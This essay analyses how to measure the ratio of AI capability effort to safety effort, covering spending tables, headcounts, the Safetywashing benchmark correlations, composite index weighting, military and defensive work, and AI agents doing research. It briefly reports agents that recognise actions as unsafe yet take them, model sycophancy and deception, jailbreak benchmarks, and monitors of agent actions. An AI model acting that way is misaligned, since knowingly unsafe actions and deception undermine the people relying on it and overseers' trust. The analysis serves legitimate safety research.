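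The contract records don't show how much of the money pays for research. Denford and colleagues sort the contracts by industry code, and nearly all the spending they could classify falls under professional and technical services or under information. A firm providing professional and technical services might design a targeting algorithm or train officers to use one. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" also misses weapons that contain AI but whose contracts don't mention it, and probably most secret work. Even if all $2.9 billion a year went to research, it would be less than a quarter of what Anthropic alone would spend on research compute in a year at its pace in the first half of 2026.

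Figures for private investment in defence are easier to find than figures for official research spending. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, puts this investment at more than $48 billion in 2025. Large deals for AI and drone companies drove the total, but it doesn't measure AI research spending, and companies can take years to spend what they raise. Venture-backed start-ups in the United States and Europe raised only $7.7 billion of new money from January to October.

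Bego also explains why military effort is hard to separate from civilian effort. Armed forces run AI systems on commercial cloud services and adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis and targeting. Amazon's and Microsoft's capital expenditure already includes the data centres behind those services, so an analyst who adds military cloud contracts to it counts some of the computing twice.

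### One safety budget, many ratios

The table divides each capability total by an assumed $500 million a year of worldwide safety spending. Because OpenAI still hasn't published its accounts, the company rows assume that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each have the same costs as Anthropic. They double Anthropic's costs for the first half of 2026 to estimate a full year.

| Capability total | Amount per year | Capability to safety | What it wrongly includes |
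|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending worldwide | $2.52 trillion | 5,040 to 1 | What customers pay to use AI |
| Capital expenditure of five technology companies | Up to $828 billion | 1,656 to 1 | Cloud services, social networks, rockets, later years' use of chips |
| Capital expenditure of four technology companies | About $730 billion | 1,460 to 1 | Cloud services, social networks, later years' use of chips |
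| The same, with the cost spread over five years | About $310 billion | 620 to 1 | Cloud services, social networks |
| Running costs of four companies like Anthropic | $136 billion | 272 to 1 | Sales, service to customers |
| Their research and development, at most | $91 billion | 182 to 1 | Administration, safety research |
| Their research compute, at least | $47.4 billion | 95 to 1 | Internal use, safety experiments |
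| US federal AI contracts, money committed | $2.9 billion | 6 to 1 | Purchases of existing technology |

Leaving aside the federal contracts, the ratio varies more than fiftyfold, although the safety budget is the same in every row.

The choice of safety total matters less, at least with the figures available. Donations alone could be as low as $250 million, while the high estimate of $880 million adds company safety staff and two government institutes. That is a factor of 3.5. The company totals in the table, from research compute to the capital expenditure of five companies, differ by a factor of 17.5. Combining the extremes gives ratios from 54 to 1 up to about 3,300 to 1. Because the two factors multiply, their contributions are easiest to compare as logarithms, and the capability total's share of the spread is

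$$\frac{\ln 17.5}{\ln 17.5 + \ln 3.5} \approx 0.70$$

So about 70 percent of the spread comes from the capability total and 30 percent from the safety total.

But the safety totals all leave out the compute that companies use for safety research, which could be worth more than everything they include. If Anthropic used 5 percent of its research compute for safety, that would cost about $590 million a year, more than the $500 million assumed for the whole world. If all four imaginary companies did the same, and an analyst moved that compute from the capability side to the safety side, the ratio for research compute would fall from 95 to 1 to about 16 to 1. At 1 percent it would still fall by half, to 48 to 1. With a 5 percent share, the safety total would account for almost half the spread. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but the companies could settle the matter by each publishing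 the share of research compute they use for safety.

### Counting people instead

Counting people gives much less lopsided ratios. The four companies had just over 11,000 employees, including the 373 safety workers Glass.ai found, or about 28 other employees for each safety worker. McAleese used a stricter count and found 105 FTEs at three of the companies, which raises the ratio to about 104 to 1 against the workforce of all four. But that workforce includes salespeople, lawyers and cooks. If a third of the employees do research (an assumption, since the companies don't say), the ratios drop to 9 to 1 with Glass.ai's count and 34 to 1 with McAleese's.

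The definition of safety affects headcount ratios more than spending ratios. Using McAleese's narrower safety count instead of Glass.ai's broad one multiplies the ratio by almost four, while counting all employees instead of only researchers multiplies it by about three. Slightly more than half of the spread therefore comes from the safety count, though the two safety counts also differ in date and in the companies they cover.

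Headcounts from different dates can also distort the ratio when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170 percent from a year earlier. Dividing the 119 safety workers that Glass.ai found in March by the September workforce gives a safety share of 2.2 percent. If growth was steady, Anthropic had about 3,200 employees in March, and the share was 3.7 percent.

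The ratio in dollars equals the ratio in people multiplied by the ratio of cost per person, and the two efforts differ most in cost per person. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $13 million a year per employee, mostly because of compute. Independent safety work costs perhaps $290,000 to $700,000 per person, so Anthropic spends roughly 19 to 46 times as much per person. Capability spending could therefore be 19 or more times safety spending even if both fields had the same number of people.

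Headcounts may also miss a growing part of the work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Staff lists don't include that work, but the company's costs include the compute used for it. The same is true of the programming that safety researchers hand to Claude.

### Where the circulating ratios come from

Globaia's ratio ranges from 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1, depending on whether big technology companies' capital expenditure counts as AI spending and whether the safety total includes safety teams inside companies. Figures from other sources come close to reproducing both ends. Dividing capital expenditure of $730 billion by $600 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range for philanthropy, gives about 1,200 to 1. Adding $190 million for company safety staff raises the safety total to $790 million. At 200 to 1, that implies $158 billion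 of capability spending, which is close to the running costs of four companies like Anthropic. Globaia may have used quite different sums, but if they were similar to these, the capability total accounts for about 85 percent of the gap between its two ratios.

Shortform credits Stuart Russell with a ratio of 2,000 to 1, without a calculation. The figure is possible, since $730 billion of capital expenditure divided by $365 million of safety donations gives 2,000 to 1, and $365 million is well within ChinaTalk's range. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that several banks expect AI capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would give the same ratio with a safety budget of $500 million. But comparing $365 million of safety spending with research compute instead of capital expenditure gives only 130 to 1.

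Switching between these totals can suggest a trend where there may be none. The forum contributor's guess of 100 to 1 in 2017 implies about $900 million for AI research, given the $9 million or so spent on safety that year. Comparing that guess with Russell's 2,000 to 1 would suggest that the balance had become twenty times worse. But the table gives 95 to 1 for research compute and at most 182 to 1 for all research and development, so comparing research with research might show little change, though the 2017 guess is too rough to be sure.

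The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is wrong in at least one place it appears. An online wiki lists it beside spending of more than $100 billion on capability and $250 million to $400 million on safety, but dividing $100 billion by those safety figures gives a ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. With a safety budget of $250 million, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require $2.5 trillion in capability spending, about the projected total for all AI spending in the world. Dividing $100 billion by $10 million, roughly what the world spent on AI safety in 2017, also gives 10,000 to 1, so perhaps someone updated the safety budget and forgot the ratio. Because the wiki prints both sums, readers can catch the error, which they can't do with the ratio of 2,000 to 1.

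## Which side of the ratio does a piece of work belong on?

Computing an effort ratio requires assigning every salary, grant and chip to either safety or capability research. Much technical work is hard to assign because it makes AI systems both safer and more capable. Headcounts mostly avoid this problem by accepting each team's own label, which works only if the label is right.

### Human feedback and interpretability

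To train a language model on human feedback, a company shows people pairs of the model's answers and asks which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. This training made language models more polite and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it also made them much more useful.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that training models on human preferences can amount to making them more intelligent, although researchers often describe these preferences as human values. Developers collect the preferences on everyday tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, where people prefer smarter answers.

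An analyst could split the cost of human feedback by what people were comparing. Suppose four large companies spend $500 million a year on human feedback, and a fifth of the comparisons concern harmful requests. With $47.4 billion of research compute and $500 million of other safety spending, the ratio of capability to safety spending is 95 to 1 if all the feedback counts as capability, 79 to 1 if a fifth counts as safety, and 47 to 1 if all of it does.

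Interpretability is harder to assign to one side. Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a pattern of activity that appears inside a model whenever it gives a deceptive answer. The company could use the pattern to catch deception. The same methods might show why the model keeps making accounting mistakes, and help the company ship a better product sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika count transparency, a broader term for such work, as safety research. But the same salary pays for both uses, and nobody knows in advance which will matter more.

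### A company that could go on either side

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks and stays under control. On its website, SSI describes safety and capability as problems to solve "in tandem" and says it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Even its stated aim therefore covers both sides of the ratio.

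Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts SSI's total reported funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia didn't disclose the amount, and Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, attributes the $5 billion figure to an unnamed source. According to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*, Nvidia said that the investment and access to its new chips would let SSI increase its compute tenfold, so much of the money will probably pay for computing.

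Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised $8 billion in total. If it spends that evenly over four years, it will spend $2 billion a year, four times the $500 million assumed for all other safety work. Counting SSI as capability work moves the ratio of capability to safety spending from 95:1 to 99:1, while counting it as safety work moves the ratio to 19:1.

In general, moving an amount $x$ from the capability side to the safety side divides the ratio of capability to safety by

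$$\left(1+\frac{x}{C}\right)\left(1+\frac{x}{S}\right)$$

where $C$ is all other capability spending and $S$ is all other safety spending. For SSI the first factor is 1.04 and the second is 5. Nearly all the change comes from the second factor because so little other money goes to safety. Using the $730 billion capital expenditure of four technology companies as the capability total would give much higher ratios, but they would still differ by a factor of five. Even counting a quarter of SSI's spending as safety would bring the ratio for research compute down to 49 to 1.

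### Judging work by its effect on the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging safety research by its effect on the balance between a model's safety and its general capability. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety metric and general capability. If both improve, the safety gain may be no larger than a generally better model would have produced.

They illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, more accurate models also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection after doing nothing but improve accuracy. One way to correct for this is to calculate

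$$\text{differential gain} = \Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the safety metric, $\Delta C$ is the change in capability, and $\beta$ is the safety improvement that usually comes with one unit of capability. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8. A method that raises safety by 6 points and capability by 5 has a differential gain of 2. A method that raises safety by 3 points and leaves capability alone has a gain of 3, although its headline result is half as large.

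Hendrycks and Mazeika call this balance a safety-capabilities ratio. It compares two properties of a model, whereas an effort ratio compares money or people, so one can improve while the other gets worse. They also suggest that more cautious researchers avoid raising general capability at all, because a more intelligent system may avoid accidents but also do more damage if someone misuses it.

Some researchers say they must advance capability, such as a model's ability to reason, to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that this isn't clearly good for safety and doesn't seem necessary, because there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on. Capability research isn't neglected, so safety researchers can study the models that others improve. Companies sometimes argue that their good motives oblige them to race ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that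 any company can reliably keep a large lead, and think that even if one could, more safety research might reduce risk more than racing would.

This is good advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it fits less well with their advice to build in safety early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A researcher who waits for others to finish a model will miss most of those decisions. Safety staff can take part in them without doing capability research, but only if they work closely with the people who do.

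### The *Safetywashing* study

Two years later, Hendrycks and other researchers examined whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything separate from capability. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), they first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then rescaled the results on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

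They then found the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This score captured 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. It captured 78 percent among 27 base models, which hadn't yet had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant.

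Next, Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings put the models in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They also calculated correlations with each model's training compute, for the 21 chat models where they could get an estimate.

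To interpret the results, they noted that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
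| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 | 0.34 |
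| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (Ren et al., 2024) found that around half the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to human feedback, because both measure how well answers match people's preferences. A company could improve either score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on alignment.

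More capable models recognised ethical norms better but were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may measure something else. They warn against relying on that distinction without checking the correlations. The strongly negative result for WMDP is less surprising, since WMDP is a knowledge test on which lower scores count as safer.

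The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of chat models. Another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term for uncertainty about the answer. That term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the score can improve even if calibration doesn't.

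Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which capability research comes to be mislabelled as safety research:

- In "safety by association", people count a project as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.
- In public relations, companies report benchmarks that improve with capability to make themselves look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.
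- In grant applications, researchers describe capability work as safety work because funders want to pay for safety.

These explanations are plausible, but the correlations don't show how often each one holds. The correlations also describe benchmarks, not projects or budgets. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration properly when researchers compare different methods on a single model. A project can therefore make real progress on a benchmark that would mislead people comparing different models.

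A high correlation doesn't make a safety property unimportant either. Heavy cars generally protect their occupants better than light ones, but crash protection still matters. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a property improves as models get larger, safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away by themselves.

### Later criticism and replications

The 2024 numbers are out of date, since models like Llama-3 70B, then near the top of the range, are far behind today's. The more lasting criticism is that the results depend on the models sampled as well as the benchmarks. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, a reader pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, after developers have learned more about safety. That could produce a correlation even if capability did not itself improve safety. Someone could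 also lower the correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training.

One of the researchers agreed that the correlations weren't causal and depended on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist in larger models. That seems reasonable, but it makes the correlations a poor permanent label. According to the summary, TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models.

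*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) repeated part of the exercise with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared their rankings of the models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were exceptions. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, which partly addresses the worry about old models.

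Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, possibly because some of these concepts have several dimensions. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlation was frequently near or below zero. If two tests of bias disagree, a researcher's measured effect on bias depends on which one they use. When they sorted benchmarks by scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching or grading by another model), a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

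*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a benchmark's classification as safety or capability can depend on its metric. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The average of a model's accuracies on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 with nine models and fell as the sample grew to 20.

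Ren and colleagues tested GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. Other researchers have since used GPQA, along with MMLU, to measure capability. The same set of science questions can therefore belong on either side of the ratio.

Newer work supports distinguishing what an AI agent knows about safety from how it acts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. It also describes preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Still, a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test measures real danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticises the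 field for overlooking decades of established methods for measuring and reducing risk.

### Can the two kinds of research be separated?

SSI's plan to solve safety and capability in tandem implies that separating them is a mistake. Some of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples support this view. An agent that understands the world better can do more and is also less likely to cause accidents. One that plans further ahead can pursue harder goals and may also avoid irreversible actions. On this view, dividing research between safety and capability is an accounting convention, like dividing the cost of a sheep's feed between wool and meat.

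That argument works for some projects but not all. Designing a faster chip is plainly capability work, and building a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas is plainly safety work. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal also suggest that researchers can measure some kinds of safety separately from general ability. In practice, though, a lot of money falls between the clear cases. SSI's spending alone could be four times all the other safety spending assumed here.

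Another objection is that technical safety research, even if people can identify it, doesn't protect anyone by itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. A model that reliably follows instructions and answers truthfully will also help someone building a dangerous AI system. Companies can use almost any improvement in alignment to release products sooner, since customers want systems that do what they ask.

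In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls one version of this the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough that people have a strong incentive to deploy it, even though they still can't trust it or explain how it works. Partial progress on alignment could therefore increase the danger. Krueger adds that even good alignment leaves a political problem, because systems that obey their developers could concentrate power, while systems that obey every user could lead to something like anarchy.

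These arguments don't show that technical safety work is harmful on average. Someone who thinks the main danger is an AI system that nobody can steer should still expect better steering to help, even if a few people misuse it. But the same technique might reduce risk in a cautious company and increase it in a reckless one, and even a careful list of research topics can't capture that difference.

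### Four ways of choosing a label

The simplest method is to label work by team. This takes little effort, and outsiders can sometimes do it from job titles, but it can count work as safety work just because a safety team did it, and it misses safety work done elsewhere. It also works badly for a company like SSI, which could treat its entire staff as one safety team.

Labelling work by its stated aim is practical because most organisations publish one, but aims are easy to state. Singh reports that 29 new AI research companies, founded over two years, have together raised $23 billion. If all of them announced that they were building safe AI and spent the money over four years, counting that spending as safety would lower the ratio of capability to safety from 95 to 1 to below 8 to 1, even if none of them changed its research.

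Classifying work by its measured effect makes it hardest for a company to earn a safety label just by claiming one, though the company can still choose convenient benchmarks. But measurements aren't available for much of the disputed work. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their method can't classify interpretability work. SSI guards its research closely, so outsiders can't measure its effects either. Results also come only after the money is spent, so they are more useful for correcting last year's ratio than for calculating this year's.

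An expert panel could classify every piece of work. Ren and colleagues would object that intuitive arguments are poor predictors of which benchmarks track capability. Their evidence is that plausible arguments exist on both sides of each question, which doesn't show that experts predict badly. A panel could test whether they do by predicting how strongly each benchmark correlates with capability before anyone calculates it. It could also divide a mixed project between the two sides of the ratio.

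Suppose five experts judge that 0, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent of SSI's spending is safety work. Their average, 30 percent, gives a ratio of 44 to 1, but the ratios from the individual judgements range from 99 to 1 down to 25 to 1. The panel should publish that range with the average, because the experts disagree about a company whose research they can't see.

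## How can money, staff, compute and defence work be combined in one index?

Even if everyone agreed on which work counts as safety, there would still be several effort ratios, and they can move in opposite directions. A composite index combines them into one number by scaling and weighting them. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's research centre wrote for indices that rank countries.

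### Components, scales, weights and aggregation

The OECD recommends starting with a theory of what the index should measure, because that determines which components belong in it. If an index measures the resources available to researchers, staff and compute both belong. Money overlaps with both because it pays for them. Suppose the safety and capability efforts each spend four-fifths of their budgets on compute and the rest on staff. An index that gives equal weight to staff, compute and money then puts about 60 percent of its weight on compute, although the published weight is a third, because most of the money component is also compute spending. The OECD also advises checking for such correlations and either correcting for them or keeping them on purpose. The easiest correction here is to leave money out, or to use it only for work such as advocacy.

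The components also need a common scale. A simple method is to divide each ratio by its value in a base year, so that they all start at 1. Missing data are a bigger problem. Whoever compiles the index has to estimate how most companies divide their compute between safety and capability research, and those estimates could affect the index more than any of the measured data.

The handbook covers several ways to set weights. Some are statistical, such as the principal component analysis that Ren and colleagues used for their capability score. Statistical methods show which parts of an index vary together, but not which of them matter for catastrophe. Others use expert judgement, for example by giving each expert a budget of points to distribute. The "benefit of the doubt" method scores each country with the weights that suit it best, and would presumably flatter AI companies in the same way.

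The aggregation method determines how far a high value in one component can make up for a low value in another, which the handbook calls compensability. Suppose a staff ratio and a compute ratio both start at 1 and have equal weight. In an ordinary average, a rise of 0.5 in one makes up for a fall of 0.5 in the other. In a geometric mean, which multiplies the components, if one halves, the other must double to make up for it, and a zero in either makes the index zero. If the index is the lower of the two ratios, a high value in one can't make up for a low value in the other.

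The OECD lets the index's builder decide whether to correct for compensability or accept it as a feature of the subject. Partial compensation seems about right for research effort. A thousand safety researchers without chips could still develop theory and write policy, but they couldn't run experiments on a large model.

### How the weights can decide the sign

Suppose that in one year safety staff grow by 25 percent and capability staff by 10 percent, while safety compute doubles and capability compute triples. The ratio of safety to capability staff rises by a factor of 1.25/1.10, or about 1.136, but the same ratio for compute falls to 2/3 of its previous value.

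Now combine them in a weighted geometric mean, with weight $w$ on staff and $1-w$ on compute. Over the year the index changes by a factor of

$$G = \left(\frac{1.25}{1.10}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1-w}$$

The index improves if $G$ is greater than 1, which means that its logarithm is greater than 0:

$$w\ln 1.136 + (1-w)\ln 0.667 > 0$$

$$0.128\,w > 0.405\,(1-w)$$

$$w > \frac{0.405}{0.405+0.128} \approx 0.76$$

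So the index improves only if staff carry more than about 76 percent of the weight. With equal weights it falls by 13 percent, and with 90 percent on staff it rises by 8 percent. Two analysts with the same data could therefore report opposite trends because they chose different weights, without either making a mistake.

The threshold also depends on how the analyst averages the ratios. If both ratios start at 1 and the analyst takes an ordinary weighted average, staff need only 71 percent of the weight. The threshold can be much lower if the analyst averages the ratios without first scaling them to the same starting value. For a company that starts at 1 to 9 by staff and 1 to 99 by compute, it is 18 percent, because the staff ratio is much larger and dominates the average. A geometric mean avoids this problem because its percentage change doesn't depend on where the ratios start.

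A theory of how inputs produce research could justify particular weights. Economists often assume that output depends on a weighted geometric mean of labour and equipment, where each weight is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. But the weights may differ between safety and capability research. Anthropic has cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

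Suppose staff have a weight of 80 percent in safety research but 40 percent in capability research. In the example, safety resources then grow by 37 percent and capability resources by 101 percent, so their ratio falls by 32 percent. If staff had a weight of 80 percent in both, the ratio would appear to rise by 2 percent. The error comes from giving both kinds of research the same weights, as any index built from a staff ratio and a compute ratio does.

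The handbook describes a long dispute about whether to build such indices. Supporters argue that a single number can measure something real and gets the attention of journalists and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights used to combine them arbitrary. I think the opponents are right in this example, because "Staff improved by 14 percent and compute worsened by 33 percent" is short enough for a headline and leaves nothing out. The supporters have a better case when there are 30 components, because readers would have to weigh them themselves and would probably do it less carefully than the index's developers.

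### Data centres

Some spending doesn't clearly belong to either effort. One way to include it is to let an item of size $X$ add to both sides of the ratio:

$$R = \frac{S+aX}{C+bX}$$

Here $S$ is safety effort and $C$ is capability effort. Each dollar spent on the item adds $a$ to $S$ as credit for safety and $b$ to $C$ for the capability or danger it creates. Including the item raises the ratio if $a/b$ is greater than $S/C$, so the item in effect has a positive weight. The weight is negative if $a/b$ is smaller than $S/C$, and zero if the analyst leaves the item out.

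Under this rule, almost any project that includes a little safety work would look like progress when the ratio of safety to capability is very low. For example, if spending on capability research is 95 times spending on safety research, a data centre that devotes 2 percent of its computing to safety research and 98 percent to capability research improves the ratio, because 2 to 98 is higher than 1 to 95.

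An index could give data centres a negative weight because more chips allow companies to train more capable models sooner. Even a centre built to serve customers can switch to research if its owner thinks that is more urgent. But a positive weight might also be justified, because safety work needs chips too. For example, Anthropic runs a monitor that checks every action its AI agents propose before they carry it out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

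The argument for giving data centres zero weight is that a building doesn't determine what people will use it for. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Counting every data centre as frontier research would therefore be wrong for most of the chips. Epoch's later *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses, including what it rents, rather than the compute it owns. Compute used is the better quantity for an effort index, with the building itself given zero weight. Spare capacity would still be worth reporting separately, because it indicates how quickly capability research could speed up.

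*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect the necessary records. Each company would log all its workloads in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), along with details such as the chip type and the purpose of the work. An auditor would separate capability research from everything else and weight the hours by chip type, because a new chip can do far more in an hour than an old one. In the paper's illustration, capability research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without any agreement to slow down and 20 percent with one.

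They warn that companies would have strong reasons to cheat and that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. That might be accurate enough to check a cut from 66 to 20 percent, but it would be much less useful for checking a safety share, which may itself be only about 6 percent of research compute.

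### Military AI

Military work can make AI more dangerous without making it more capable. If an army connects an existing language model to its targeting system, for example, the model's mistakes can kill people. An index meant to track danger should therefore give such work a negative weight. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, added military use as an indicator in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) this year. The institute reports that its reviewers see the industry's turn to military work as an emerging source of harm. The reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

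But some military money pays for protection. Armies need systems that work under attack and obey orders, and testing for those qualities is safety work, at least in the broad sense. Deterrence is a more contested reason to give military spending a positive weight. Someone who thinks a military lead for democracies prevents wars will count even a targeting system as protection, and I don't see how an index could settle whether that view is right.

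A weight of zero for military spending is easier to defend if the index measures research effort, because buying an existing system for a new use isn't capability research. The choice makes little difference if every dollar has the same weight. Adding the $2.9 billion a year of US federal AI contracts to the cost of company research compute raises the ratio of capability to safety from 95 to 1 to 101 to 1. But if a military dollar adds as much danger as ten dollars of frontier research, the ratio becomes 153 to 1, and most of that increase comes from the weight of ten, which would be a guess.

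Military use is clearer as a separate indicator, based on what the systems do and who can stop them. Spending is a poor substitute because a contract to schedule truck repairs can cost more than one to select targets.

### Defensive technology

Better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics can reduce the harm from AI without making any AI system safer. For example, air filters in public buildings would slow the spread of a virus designed with a chatbot's help, even if all the chatbot's safeguards had failed. This is a strong case for giving defence work a positive weight in the index, especially for people who doubt that companies can prevent all misuse.

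The case for giving defence work zero weight is that most of it would happen anyway. Hospitals want clean air because of ordinary flu, and banks had computer security long before chatbots existed. The budgets are also so large that they could outweigh everything else in the index. If the world spends $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, counting 1 percent of it as safety effort would cut the ratio for research compute from 95:1 to 19:1. Counting 10 percent would cut it to 2.3:1, and the imbalance would appear nearly solved even though no AI safety researchers had been added.

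Some defensive work might deserve a negative weight because it creates tools for attackers. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and in some cases wrote working attacks for less than $50. A system that helps a software company repair its products can also help a criminal break into them. Biologists who study dangerous viruses to design vaccines face a similar problem.

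A reasonable compromise is to count defence work in proportion to the share of its expected benefit that comes from protection against AI. If a tenth of the expected benefit of an air filtration programme comes from stopping AI-assisted attacks, the index would include a tenth of the programme's cost. Nobody knows that fraction precisely, so reports should give the index both with and without defence work.

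### When AI agents do the research

Headcount, always an imperfect measure of research effort, is becoming less accurate because AI now does some of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

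An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, or 4.2 times a normal working week, so 30,000 agents work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. That is more than twenty times Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300. Converting by cost gives a much smaller number. In the experiment described below, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If Anthropic's agents cost the same, they amount to about 3,400 people, a moderate addition to the workforce.

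Anthropic also tried to measure the work directly, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL4, where AI "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. AI led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

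These ratings could be wrong in either direction because an AI model produced them, as Anthropic acknowledges. A more basic objection to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, raised by a reader on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI changes what work a company does. If agents run a thousand small experiments that no person would have bothered with, AI's share of the work rises even if people do as much as before.

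Headcounts could miss safety research done by AI agents, such as the experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten known problems in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could also see the other agents' results and build on their code.

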